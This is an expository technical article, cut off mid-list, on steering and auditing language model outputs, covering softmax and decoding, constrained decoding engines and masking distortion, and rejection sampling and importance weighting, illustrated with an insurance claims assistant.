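# Steering and Controlling Language Model Outputs: Adapting Models to Tasks and Auditing the Result

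## How a language model writes, and where its output can be controlled

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Companies that deploy these models in chat assistants, coding tools and automated clerks usually want the output to be fluent and also to meet specific conditions, such as following a fixed format, keeping a certain tone or never making some statements. Researchers call this controllable text generation. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, define it as building a set of conditions into generation while keeping the text fluent, helpful and varied. Companies also need to find out whether the conditions hold once real users arrive. Li (2025), in *Controlling Language Models*, writes that deployment often requires both customising a model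 for its task and rigorously auditing its behaviour.

An insurer might build a claims assistant on such a model. The assistant reads a customer's claim and the policy, then returns a record in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields that other software can read. The `decision` field must be `approve`, `decline`, `refer` or `request_documents`, and the `explanation` field must give the reason in neutral language. The assistant must never promise payment, because a human handler releases the money even for approved claims, and a customer may try to enforce a written promise.

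### From a prompt to a next-token distribution

Before the model runs, a program splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model reads and writes only tokens. The word "decline" may be one token for one model and two for another, which complicates software that must enforce a rule token by token.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, processes tokens. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block gathers information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block transforms the result. Each block adds its output to the incoming vector rather than overwriting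 it. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the activation at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

A function known as softmax converts logits into probabilities. Write s_i for the logit of token i:

p(i) = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

If there were only three possible tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax would give them probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The full list of such probabilities is the next-token distribution. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by about 2.7, so small changes to logits can have large effects. Softmax alone leaves every token some chance, because the exponential of a finite number is never zero. Good instructions can therefore make a broken record or a promise of payment very unlikely, but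 something outside the softmax has to remove a token to make it impossible.

### From distributions to a text

The model's calculation yields a distribution, and a separate procedure, decoding, turns it into text. It picks one token, appends it to the prompt, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

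p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose a customer asks for the status of a claim, and the model gives "Under" a probability of 0.6 as the first token. After "Under" it gives "review" 0.5, and after "Under review" it gives the end marker 0.9. The three-token response then has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. The other opening is "Needs", at 0.4, followed by "documents" at 0.9 and the end marker at 0.95, so that response has probability 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.34. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, starts with "Under" and so cannot produce "Needs documents", the more likely response.

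Searching harder for the single most probable text is a poor idea anyway. In *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) note that exact search in machine translation often returned an empty sentence. They compare this to flipping a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, where the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, even though that sequence is very unlikely. Most systems therefore draw tokens at random from the distribution, usually after sharpening or trimming it. The most common adjustment is to divide every logit by a number, called the temperature, before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities of the three tokens above would change from 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% to 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Other methods remove the least probable tokens and sample from the rest.

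Recent models produce a long stretch of reasoning before the answer. On Claude Opus 5.5, the customer cannot switch this off, and the interface leaves out the reasoning text by default, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. The product formula still holds, but it now gives the probability of the reasoning and answer together. The probability of the visible answer alone is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, which nobody can calculate. One can only estimate it by sending the same claim many times and counting how often the answer appears. Control means changing the distribution of answers. A single well-behaved response is only one draw from that distribution, so it is not enough to show that the distribution has changed.

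### The points of intervention

There are five places at which a developer can do that. In the order in which text passes through the system:

| Point | What the developer changes | For the claims assistant | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text the model reads | Instructions, plus a few model answers | Sending text and reading the reply |
| Weights | The model's learned numbers, or a small set added to them | Training on past decision letters | The weights, or a provider that trains on the customer's behalf |
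| Activations | The vectors between layers, during generation | Adding a vector associated with neutral tone | The running model's internals |
| Logits | The scores, just before the choice of token | Removing any token that would break the JSON | The scores at every step, and the power to alter them |
| Selection | Which finished text goes out | Generating eight responses and sending the best | Several replies, and a way to score them |

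*Diff Mining* (2026) gives the usual names for these levels of access. White-box methods have access to the model's internals, black-box methods only to the text it generates, and grey-box methods to the next-token distributions but nothing deeper. Control at the logits requires slightly more than grey-box access, because the developer must be able to change the distribution as well as read it. OpenAI's interface partly allows this by letting a developer give chosen tokens a bias between −100 and 100, which the system adds to their logits before sampling. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes −100 as effectively a ban. But the developer fixes the list of biases when sending the request, whereas a format rule permits different tokens at each step. For example, it may allow a closing brace at the end of a record but not at the start.

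Providers of closed models, which customers can reach only through the provider's interface, are withdrawing the controls in the middle rows of the table. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) tracked which of these models return token probabilities. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned the top 20 at each step, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google's Gemini stopped returning them with version 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude never did. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra accepts neither a temperature setting nor a request for token probabilities. Access to weights is also shrinking. OpenAI closed its self-serve training to new organisations in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027, though models they have already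 trained will run until the underlying model retires.

Providers still offer one kind of logit-level control, which they run themselves. The customer supplies a description of the permitted JSON, and the provider returns output that matches it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic sell this as structured outputs. Selection is also still possible, but newer OpenAI models don't support requests for several responses at once, so choosing the best of eight means sending the claim eight times. An insurer using a leading closed model can therefore control its output only through the prompt, the provider's format enforcement and selection. To work on activations or set its own rules for the logits, the insurer has to run a model whose weights are public.

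### Turning the requirements into tests

Liang and colleagues divide control tasks into hard control, over structure and specific content, and soft control, over attributes such as tone. The insurer's JSON rule is clearly hard control, and its requirement for a neutral explanation is clearly soft control. The ban on promises fits neither category very well, because it concerns meaning, as tone does, but allows almost no exceptions, as with a format rule.

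A short program can determine in every case whether the format is correct. It parses the record and looks up the decision in a list of four. Two people who run it get the same answer, it costs almost nothing to run, and finding the failure rate only requires counting the failures. But the program checks only the format, so a valid record that declines a claim the policy covers still passes.

No program can settle whether an explanation is neutral, so someone has to judge. For large volumes, the judge is now usually another language model working from a written rubric, and its scores are useful only to the extent that they agree with those of careful human readers. Those readers also disagree with each other. In a set of news summaries that Hsiao used, experts agreed well on whether a summary was faithful to its source (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on whether it had picked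 out what was important (0.40). Neutrality is probably closer to importance in this respect. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) treats human agreement as the practical upper limit for an automated judge, and its own judge's agreement with humans was low in absolute terms. The correlation between the judge's scores and the average of three human raters was 0.575 on an image-generation task, 0.171 on an outreach task and 0.156 on inventing acronyms.

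A judge model giving the same verdict twice is weak evidence that the verdict is right. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which collected 541,000 judgments from 21 models, found that judges with high consistency across repeated runs often had a severe bias towards answers in a particular position. A usable style test therefore starts with several people who score a sample without knowing which system wrote each text. The insurer then needs to know how closely these people agree with one another and with the judge.

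Testing the prohibition requires evidence about rare events. Suppose the insurer handles 100,000 claims a year and will tolerate one promise in 10,000 responses, or ten a year. A model at exactly that rate would make no promises in a test of 1,000 responses about 90% of the time, and many somewhat worse models would also pass, so a clean result is weak evidence. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless explanations, 10,000 responses will yield about 100 false alarms for each real promise, and a human has to read them all. An error rate of 1% is also optimistic. On the related question of whether a text is faithful to its source, the newer leading models in Hsiao's tests scored between 81% and 83% with a standard rubric, averaging their accuracy on faithful and unfaithful texts.

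The rate also depends on who is asking. A customer with a leaking roof may plead for a yes, and a fraudster may word a claim to extract one. An average over ordinary claims does not cover either case, so the insurer also needs methods that search for the inputs that produce a promise.

### The prompt as the baseline

Every method in the table has to beat a well-written prompt on these tests. A prompt needs the least access, takes minutes to change, and can be undone by restoring the old text. Prompting has also become more effective. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following instructions than its predecessors and gives developers ready-made wording for tone and formatting. Training requires data and upkeep, and altering activations requires running the model oneself. If an insurer compares a trained model with a one-line prompt, the result mostly reflects how weak the prompt was.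 A fair comparison uses the same claims and the same judge for both, and puts about as much effort into wording the prompt as into the other method.

The prompt has a weakness as a means of control, because the model reads instructions and claim documents as one sequence of tokens and nothing in its calculation separates them. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in files it has access to, and recommends that developers audit those files. An insurer can audit the files it writes itself, but its customers write the rest.

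### How far a method moves the model

All five interventions change the probabilities of responses, so one measure can compare them. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over the responses y that the changed system produces, where q(y) is the probability of a response under the changed system and p(y) is its probability under the original: D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the original approves 70% of a batch of similar claims and the changed system approves 50%, the divergence between their decisions is about 0.09. The order of the two systems matters. Banning responses that made up 5% of the original's output gives a divergence of 0.05 in this direction and infinity in the other, because the original can produce responses that the changed system cannot.

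Developers also use this measure during training to limit how far a model moves from the original. A common training objective, which Welleck and colleagues set out, rewards a model for high-scoring responses and subtracts β for each unit of divergence. The optimal solution multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If one response scores one point higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 2.7 at β = 1. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, so the original probabilities have little influence.

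It is less settled whether a small divergence from the original model means little loss of its existing abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on new tasks by several methods and found that divergence, measured on the new task alone, predicted how much performance the models lost on older tasks. It accounted for 96% of the variation in that loss in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) repeated the comparison and found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six data points for each combination of model and task. Divergence is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but it does not replace testing the old abilities directly.

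*TMS* (2026) proves a loose bound on the change in the average of any score between 0 and 1. The change is at most the square root of twice the divergence, averaged over prompts, though the inequality behind the proof supports a bound half that size. Even under the tighter bound, a divergence of 0.02 on every prompt allows a shift of ten percentage points. That may be tolerable for a tone score, but it would allow 1,000 more responses in every 10,000 to promise payment. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would require a divergence of 0.00000002.

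## Forcing the output into a required format

A format rule needs no such bound, because software can reduce the probability of breaking it to zero. A good prompt can get close, but it can't guarantee that the next reply will be valid. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave school-level maths problems to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and asked for the answers in JSON. With a short hand-written prompt, the model solved 95.7% of the problems, but none of its replies parsed because it wrapped every record in the marks that make a chat window display text as code. After the team's own automatic prompt rewriter revised the instructions, 95.2% of replies were both correct and valid.

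Constrained decoding works on the logits instead. Before the model generates each token, a program called an engine removes every token that could no longer lead to a valid record.

### From a schema to a set of permitted tokens

The developer writes a schema, which lists the fields of the record and what each may contain. The engine translates it into a grammar, a set of rules for building every permitted text. For the claims record, leaving out optional spaces, the main rules are:

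```
record → {"decision":"⟨choice⟩","explanation":"⟨text⟩"}
choice → approve | decline | refer | request_documents
```

Another rule lets ⟨text⟩ be any run of characters that does not close the quotation early.

From the grammar the engine builds an automaton, a simple machine that reads one character at a time and moves from state to state. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) gives the standard definition, which has five parts (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F). Q is the set of states and Σ the alphabet. The function δ gives the next state for each state and character, q₀ is the starting state, and F contains the states in which a text may end. A state is live if some route leads from it to a state in F. The permitted tokens in state q are those that end in a live state:

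V(q) = { w : δ*(q, w) is live }

Here δ*(q, w) is the state that the automaton reaches after reading all the characters of token w.

Once the model has written `{"decision":"`, the next character can only be "a", "d" or "r". The token "refer" is permitted, and so is the fragment "re", which could still become "refer" or "request_documents". The token "deny" fails at its third letter, because the only permitted word that starts with "de" continues with "c". The engine sets the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of exactly zero. It then divides the surviving probabilities by their sum, the permitted mass, and the decoder samples as usual. Suppose the model's distribution at this point is as follows:

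| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| approve | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| decline | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| refer | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| request | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| deny | 0.40 | 0 |
| other forbidden tokens | 0.10 | 0 |

The permitted tokens have a total probability of 0.5, so masking doubles the probability of each. Before masking, half of the probability lay on refusing the claim, mostly under the word "deny". Masking spreads the probability of "deny" proportionally over all the permitted tokens instead of moving it all to the synonym "decline", and approval rises from 30% to 60%. The insurer's prompt should therefore name the four permitted words, so that little probability falls on anything else. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) excluded the combination of a grammar with a prompt that never mentions the format from its experiments, because it produced incoherent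 text.

### How engines keep up with the model

A vocabulary can hold more than 100,000 tokens, and checking each one at every step would slow generation badly. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) describes how to do the checking before generation starts. The accompanying library, Outlines, goes through the vocabulary once for each state of the automaton and stores the permitted tokens, so each generation step needs only a lookup. The paper illustrates this with a grammar for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five strings, "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, every string except "A" is permitted. After ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" are permitted.

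This works for a flat record like the insurer's. But JSON allows records inside records to any depth, and an automaton with a fixed number of states cannot count how many are still open. Engines for full JSON therefore add a stack, which lists the open structures. Because the stack can grow without limit, no table can cover every case in advance.

Tokens add a further difficulty because they often cross the boundaries of the grammar. For example, a vocabulary may contain a quotation mark and a comma as a single token. In the claims record, the quotation mark would close the decision, and the comma would belong to the surrounding record. The same token is illegal at the end of the explanation, where a brace must follow the quotation mark. The engine must therefore check the grammar beyond the current string to determine whether the token is allowed. Forbidding all such tokens would push the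 model to write the record in smaller tokens than it normally uses.

Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *XGrammar*, found that few tokens need this wider check. With the 128,000-token vocabulary of Llama 3.1 and a JSON grammar, the engine can accept or reject all but 1,134 tokens using only its position in the current rule, and it stores those results in advance. They cut that number to 120 by also computing what can follow each rule. The engine checks the remaining tokens during generation, while the graphics processor runs the model.

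Software agents have since made the task harder, because one request may offer the model hundreds of tools, each with its own schema. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) present an engine that reuses stored results wherever two grammars share a part and delays other calculations until generation reaches them. They report that it prepares grammars more than six times as fast as earlier engines. The engine can also leave text unconstrained until a chosen marker appears, so a model can reason freely before answering in the required format. It is now part of vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running models.

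### How much of a schema the engine enforces

The guarantee depends on how accurately the engine translates the schema into a grammar. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 9,558 schemas from real software for *JSONSchemaBench*, including function definitions, configuration files and newspaper systems. They ran four open engines with one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and tested OpenAI's and Google's interfaces with those companies' own models. They generated one response per schema and counted an engine as failing on a schema if it took more than 40 seconds to prepare the grammar or more than 40 seconds to generate the response. The table gives the share of schemas that led to a valid record.

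| System | Function calls | Medium GitHub schemas | Hard GitHub schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no engine | 90% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 69% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 12% | 9% |
| Google Gemini | 86% | under 1% supported | under 1% supported |

OpenAI's low figures come mostly from refusals. Its interface accepted only 13% of the medium schemas, but 92% of those produced valid records. On five of the seven datasets with OpenAI results, every accepted schema produced valid records. XGrammar rarely refused but often failed to enforce the schema. On the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories, it raised errors in only three but let invalid records through in 38, compared with one for Guidance. Developers can see a refusal, but they get no warning when an engine ignores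 part of a schema. The insurer should therefore run a separate validator on each finished record, even with enforcement switched on.

Speed also varied widely. The team ran the speed tests on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. On function calls, it took about 15 milliseconds per token without an engine, 30 with Outlines and 6 with Guidance. Guidance, whose engine is called llguidance, was faster than the unconstrained model because it fills in text that the format fully determines, such as a field name, without running the model. Its lead warrants some caution because the benchmark is in the Guidance project's own code repository. The results also date from January 2025, and several of these systems have changed since.

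Commercial interfaces still mainly enforce JSON. Of those that Lee and colleagues tested in spring 2026, only OpenAI's could enforce other grammars, such as one for XML. Anthropic's and xAI's enforced only JSON. The claims record needs only two strings, one of them from a fixed list.

### What masking does to the probability of a whole text

Write Zₜ for the permitted mass at step t. Masking changes the probability of a permitted token from p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) to that number divided by Zₜ. Multiplying the steps together gives, for any valid text y:

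p_masked(y | x) = p(y | x) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Masking gives invalid texts zero probability. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that it can also change the relative odds of two valid texts, because the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step depends on the tokens already generated.

In the table above, "refer" and "request" each have a probability of 0.05 before masking. Suppose that "refer" is always followed by the closing quotation mark, while "request" is followed by "_documents" only 20% of the time and otherwise by something forbidden, such as "_info". In the original distribution, `refer` is then five times as likely as `request_documents` (0.05 against 0.01). Masking divides each of these probabilities by the permitted mass along its path. For `refer`, that mass is 0.5, so its probability becomes 0.05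 / 0.5 = 0.10. For `request_documents`, it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so its probability becomes 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.10. The two decisions are now equally likely because, when the decoder chose "request", the mask could not reflect that most continuations would be forbidden. Sampling from the conditional distribution would keep the five-to-one ratio but require extra computation.

The permitted masses can also be used to measure how far masking moves the model's output distribution. Reddy and colleagues show that the KL divergence of the masked distribution from the original is the sum of log(1/Zₜ) over the tokens in an output, averaged over the masked outputs. In the example this is about 0.85, and the first token contributes 0.69. If the prompt had led the model to put 99% of its probability on permitted first tokens, the first token would have contributed only 0.01.

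### Whether masking harms reasoning

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that strict output formats tended to hurt performance on multi-step reasoning but sometimes helped with classification. Letting the model answer in prose and converting the answer afterwards avoided nearly all of the loss. The makers of Outlines replied that the study's prompts and schemas were poor. Geng and colleagues (2025) then reran three reasoning tasks using the prompts from that reply, with a field for reasoning before the answer. Every constrained decoding engine they tested did at least as well as the unconstrained model, with gains of up to 3.7 percentage points.

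According to Lee and colleagues' summary, Banerjee and colleagues proved in 2025 that a model whose grammar permits only a finite set of answers, with no room for reasoning, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which a circuit of fixed depth can solve however large the input. A model normally gets past this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. A record with only a `decision` field would leave no room for such steps unless the model reasoned before starting the record. Putting `explanation` before `decision` would provide some room.

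Reddy and colleagues, writing in March 2026, blamed the mask itself. They let the model write a free draft, then generate the record under constraints with the draft in its context, which makes the required tokens more likely. Average accuracy rose from 32.9% to 43.5% across four datasets and six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They also measured the effects of the prompt and the mask separately on competition maths problems. Their largest model got 76.0% right with a plain prompt, 70.8% when the prompt described the JSON format, and 47.6% when masking was added to that prompt.

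That last drop comes from an uneven comparison. The 47.6% matches the paper's main result for answers that were both correct and valid, whereas the 70.8% counts correct answers in any form. In the main results, prompting with a format description and no mask yields 47.0% correct and valid answers. Masking and prompting alone differ by at most 3.4 points on this stricter score for all six models. Many of the answers that masking appeared to lose were therefore probably never in a usable format. This problem doesn't undermine the benefit of drafting, because the main results use the stricter score for every method.

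In April, Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, using the same prompt with and without the mask. Across six open models, asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered them by a further 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant loss or gain, 36 already showed it without the mask. Masking caused larger losses for maths in JSON, where Qwen3-8B, for instance, lost 9.1 points without the mask and 15.6 with it. Answering freely and reformatting in a second call raised scores in 42 of 72 combinations and lowered them in two. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost almost nothing in any format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a separate causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

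The most detailed test of masking under matched conditions came in October 2026. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, used eleven open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and kept the prompt and the expected format fixed while they switched the mask on and off. They separated three kinds of constraint:

- Format constraints enforce the JSON but let the answer field hold any string.
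- Validity constraints add what the question reveals about the answer, such as that it must be a whole number from 0 to 999.
- Reasoning constraints restrict the working itself, here by making it open with "Let's think step by step".

Format constraints helped where a model kept breaking the format and did little elsewhere. On school maths, they raised the share of Gemma 2 9B's records that could be parsed from 0.2% to 100%. Validity constraints gave steadier gains, the largest on a task that asks for the last letters of four names. Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% both with no constraint and with the format constraint, and 71.0% when a validity constraint required exactly four letters. The paper's headline gain of 17.4% is this difference in percentage points. In one response, the model correctly listed o, y, a and a in its reasoning but answered "oya", and the constraint restored the missing letter.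 Most such repairs fixed copying and spacing, so a model that copies reliably gains less. Qwen3.5-27B rose one point, from 94.7% to 95.7%. Reasoning constraints gave mixed results, and on a 2026 mathematics competition they lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score from 62.2% to 55.6%.

It is still risky to make a model reason inside the JSON. Llama 3 8B scored 71.0% when it reasoned freely before writing the JSON record, but 2.0% when it had to reason in a JSON field, with the same constraints on the answer. The matched comparison shows that the mask did not cause this gap.

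Nguyen and colleagues also offer a proof, based on the product formula, that masking cannot hurt. The proof holds the prompt and the reasoning fixed and calls the correct answer y*. If the mask permits y*, the new probability of y* is the old one divided by a product of numbers no greater than 1, so it cannot fall. It rises whenever the mask removes any probability along the path of y*. The algebra is right, and the result also holds for greedy decoding, because a permitted token that was the most likely remains the most likely when the mask removes other tokens. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions that the prompt and reasoning are fixed and that the mask permits y*.

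Tam and colleagues worried about the case where the mask is active while the model reasons, because it can then change the reasoning. Fixing the reasoning rules this out. The mask must also permit the correct answer in the words the model would use. In a small test, the researchers asked for film reviews to be labelled "Positive" or "Negative" but permitted only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points.

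The definition of harm matters even more for the insurer. Suppose that `decline` is the right decision in the example above. Masking doubles its probability from 10% to 20%, which is consistent with the proof. But it also raises the probability of a valid record with a wrong decision from 36% to 80%, because the 54% of outputs that were invalid are now valid. In the proof, unusable and wrong answers count as equally bad, but a claims department would usually prefer an unusable one, because it can send a broken record to a human, whereas a wrongful approval looks like any other approval. On this evidence, the insurer should let the model reason freely, name the permitted decisions in the prompt, and constrain only the final record.

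### How enforced formats fail

Truncation is the easiest failure to detect because truncated records lack a closing brace and stop exactly at the length limit. The mask ensures that a partial record can still become valid, but it cannot ensure that the model finishes before the limit. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tests, 90.8% to 98.0% of masked outputs followed the schema, depending on the model. Setting a maximum length for the explanation in the schema would let the record close in time, but might cut the explanation off mid-sentence.

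Output can fit the required format and still contain almost nothing useful. When Lee and colleagues applied an XML grammar to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, its accuracy on maths fell by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. Its outputs shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, while JSON caused no such collapse. Galeone and colleagues found that 52.4% of Gemma 2 9B's outputs were exact duplicates when they enforced JSON without asking for it in the prompt. A sudden fall in length or a run of identical explanations is therefore a good reason to check a sample by hand.

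False values are harder to spot. Geng and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a model about to write "89,000" in a field that forbids commas. With the comma blocked, the model might add an extra zero and produce 890000, a valid number ten times too large. A required field can also lead to a false value when the claim lacks the information, because the grammar doesn't let the model leave the field out. The schema should offer an alternative, such as an empty value or the decision `refer`. With access to the logits, the insurer can also look for records with a low permitted mass. Reddy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between the logarithm of that mass, summed over the record, and whether the final answer was correct.

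The wording of the schema can also change the answers, because the model processes each field name before it generates the value. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) changed only the field name "steps", replacing it with a sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step. On school maths, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 81.3% to 89.1%, while Llama 3.2 3B fell from 60.5% to 48.5%. With the same sentence in the prompt as well, the Llama model reached 68.5%. Even renaming `explanation` to `reason_for_refusal` could shift the tone of the insurer's letters or even the decisions. Any change to the schema therefore calls for the same tests as a change to the prompt.

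## Meeting a rule without distorting the model's other choices

A mask guarantees the form of the record, but it can change which decision the record contains. In the example of `refer` and `request_documents`, masking turned odds of five to one into even odds. An insurer that has tested how often its model refers claims will want enforcement to leave that balance alone. The distribution that does this is the model's own distribution over whole texts, restricted to the valid ones and rescaled to sum to 1:

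p(y | x, valid) = p(y | x) / Z for a valid text y, and 0 for any other

Z is the total probability the model gives to valid texts, which is also the share of its unconstrained replies that would be valid. Dividing each valid text's probability by Z gives what researchers call the conditional distribution. Because Z is the same for every valid text, one that was five times as likely as another stays five times as likely.

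### How far masking can miss

Suppose a model starts its answer with token A 90% of the time and token B 10% of the time. Each token has only one valid ending, which the model would write 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. The mask permits both first tokens, because both can lead to valid text, and then forces the valid ending.

| Text | Model alone | Masking | Conditional distribution |
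|---|---|---|---|
| A and its valid ending | 0.009 | 0.900 | 0.091 |
| B and its valid ending | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.909 |
| Anything invalid | 0.901 | 0 | 0 |

If B's text is the correct answer, masking raises its probability from 9% to 10%, while the conditional distribution raises it to 91%. The masking result agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' proof that masking cannot lower the chance of a permitted correct answer. If A's text is correct, masking produces it 90% of the time and the conditional distribution only 9%. The conditional distribution preserves the model's relative probabilities for the permitted texts, so it favors the correct answer only if the model does.

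Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, show the same problem in ordinary prose. They asked a model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. With a mask, the model wrote "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and couldn't finish the last word. The mask had allowed "mortg" because it was still within the limit. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed any five-digit string starting with 1, but only 00000 among those starting with 0. The share ending in 1 fell to 30%, because the decoder chose 0 first about half the time and could then produce only 00000.

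To sample from the conditional distribution token by token, a decoder must multiply each token's probability by its future validity, the chance that the model would finish the text validly after that token without any constraint. In the example, that gives 0.9 × 0.01 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 for B. A mask in effect sets the future validity of every permitted token to 1. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that masking is exact only when all permitted tokens have the same future validity. They also prove that computing future validity exactly is #P-hard for general grammars, so no efficient method is known.

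Total variation distance measures the distortion as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. For Qwen3-8B, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 on sets of JSON records small enough to list in full, with 3 to 24 valid strings each, compared with 0.81 in the A/B example. The distortion can therefore be large even for simple JSON, although these record sets were chosen for exact calculation and may not resemble a typical company's schema.

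### Rejection sampling

The simplest remedy is to let the model write freely, check the finished text, and try again if it is invalid. The first valid text is an exact draw from the conditional distribution. The average number of attempts is 1/Z, which is about ten in the A/B example and 1.05 for a model that follows the format 95% of the time.

Rejection sampling needs only the finished text, so it works with closed models and with any checker, including one that looks for promises of payment. The insurer can limit the number of attempts and send claims that reach the limit to a human handler. The method fails when valid replies are very rare. If one reply in a million is valid, getting a valid one takes a million attempts on average.

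### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts out as ordinary masking, with the estimated future validity of every permitted token set to 1. After each sample, it lowers these estimates to account for the probability the mask removed along the way.

In the A/B example, the first sample probably starts with A. Forbidden tokens had 99% of the probability after A, so the algorithm cuts A's future validity to 0.01. On the next attempt, A has a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and B has a weight of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so B's probability rises from 10% to 92%. Once the algorithm has also sampled B, it corrects B's future validity to 0.9, and the probabilities match the conditional distribution exactly.

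Real grammars have far more branches. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per problem from Mistral-7B on sets of programming and parsing problems. On one programming problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct samples and masking produced 12. On another, ASAp converged slowly and produced 69, while masking produced 363 because it happened to favour the most likely answer. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that this happens because the algorithm has to discover each invalid text before it can exclude it, and the number of invalid texts grows exponentially with length.

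The estimates also depend on the prompt. A programmer who wants hundreds of test cases from one prompt can reuse them, but an insurer who sends each claim once would need new estimates for every claim.

### Importance weighting

A third approach keeps the mask and corrects for it afterwards. The program generates several texts with the mask on. For each text, it takes the total probability the model gave the permitted tokens at each step and multiplies these totals together to get a weight. Masking divided the text's original probability by this same product, so the weight corrects the inflated probability. The program then picks one text at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

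In the A/B example, both first tokens are permitted, so the permitted mass at the first step is 1. At the second step it is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. Ten masked texts would on average contain nine A's, with a total weight of 0.09, and one B, with a weight of 0.9. The program then picks B 91% of the time, as it should.

But weighting can only choose among texts that the mask has produced. A set of ten masked texts contains no B 35% of the time, and then the program has to return A. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, note that the number of texts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the conditional and masked distributions. Another weakness is that the program finishes every text before comparing them, even those whose weights were already low after a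 few tokens.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo compares the texts while they are still being written. Statisticians had long used it for other problems, and Lew and colleagues proposed it in 2023 as a way to steer large language models. The algorithm keeps N partial texts, usually called particles, each with a starting weight of 1, and repeats three steps until all are complete:

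1. **Extend.** Add the next token to each candidate, with the mask on.
2. **Weight.** Multiply each candidate's weight by the permitted mass at that step. If a further checker rejects the text so far, set the weight to zero.
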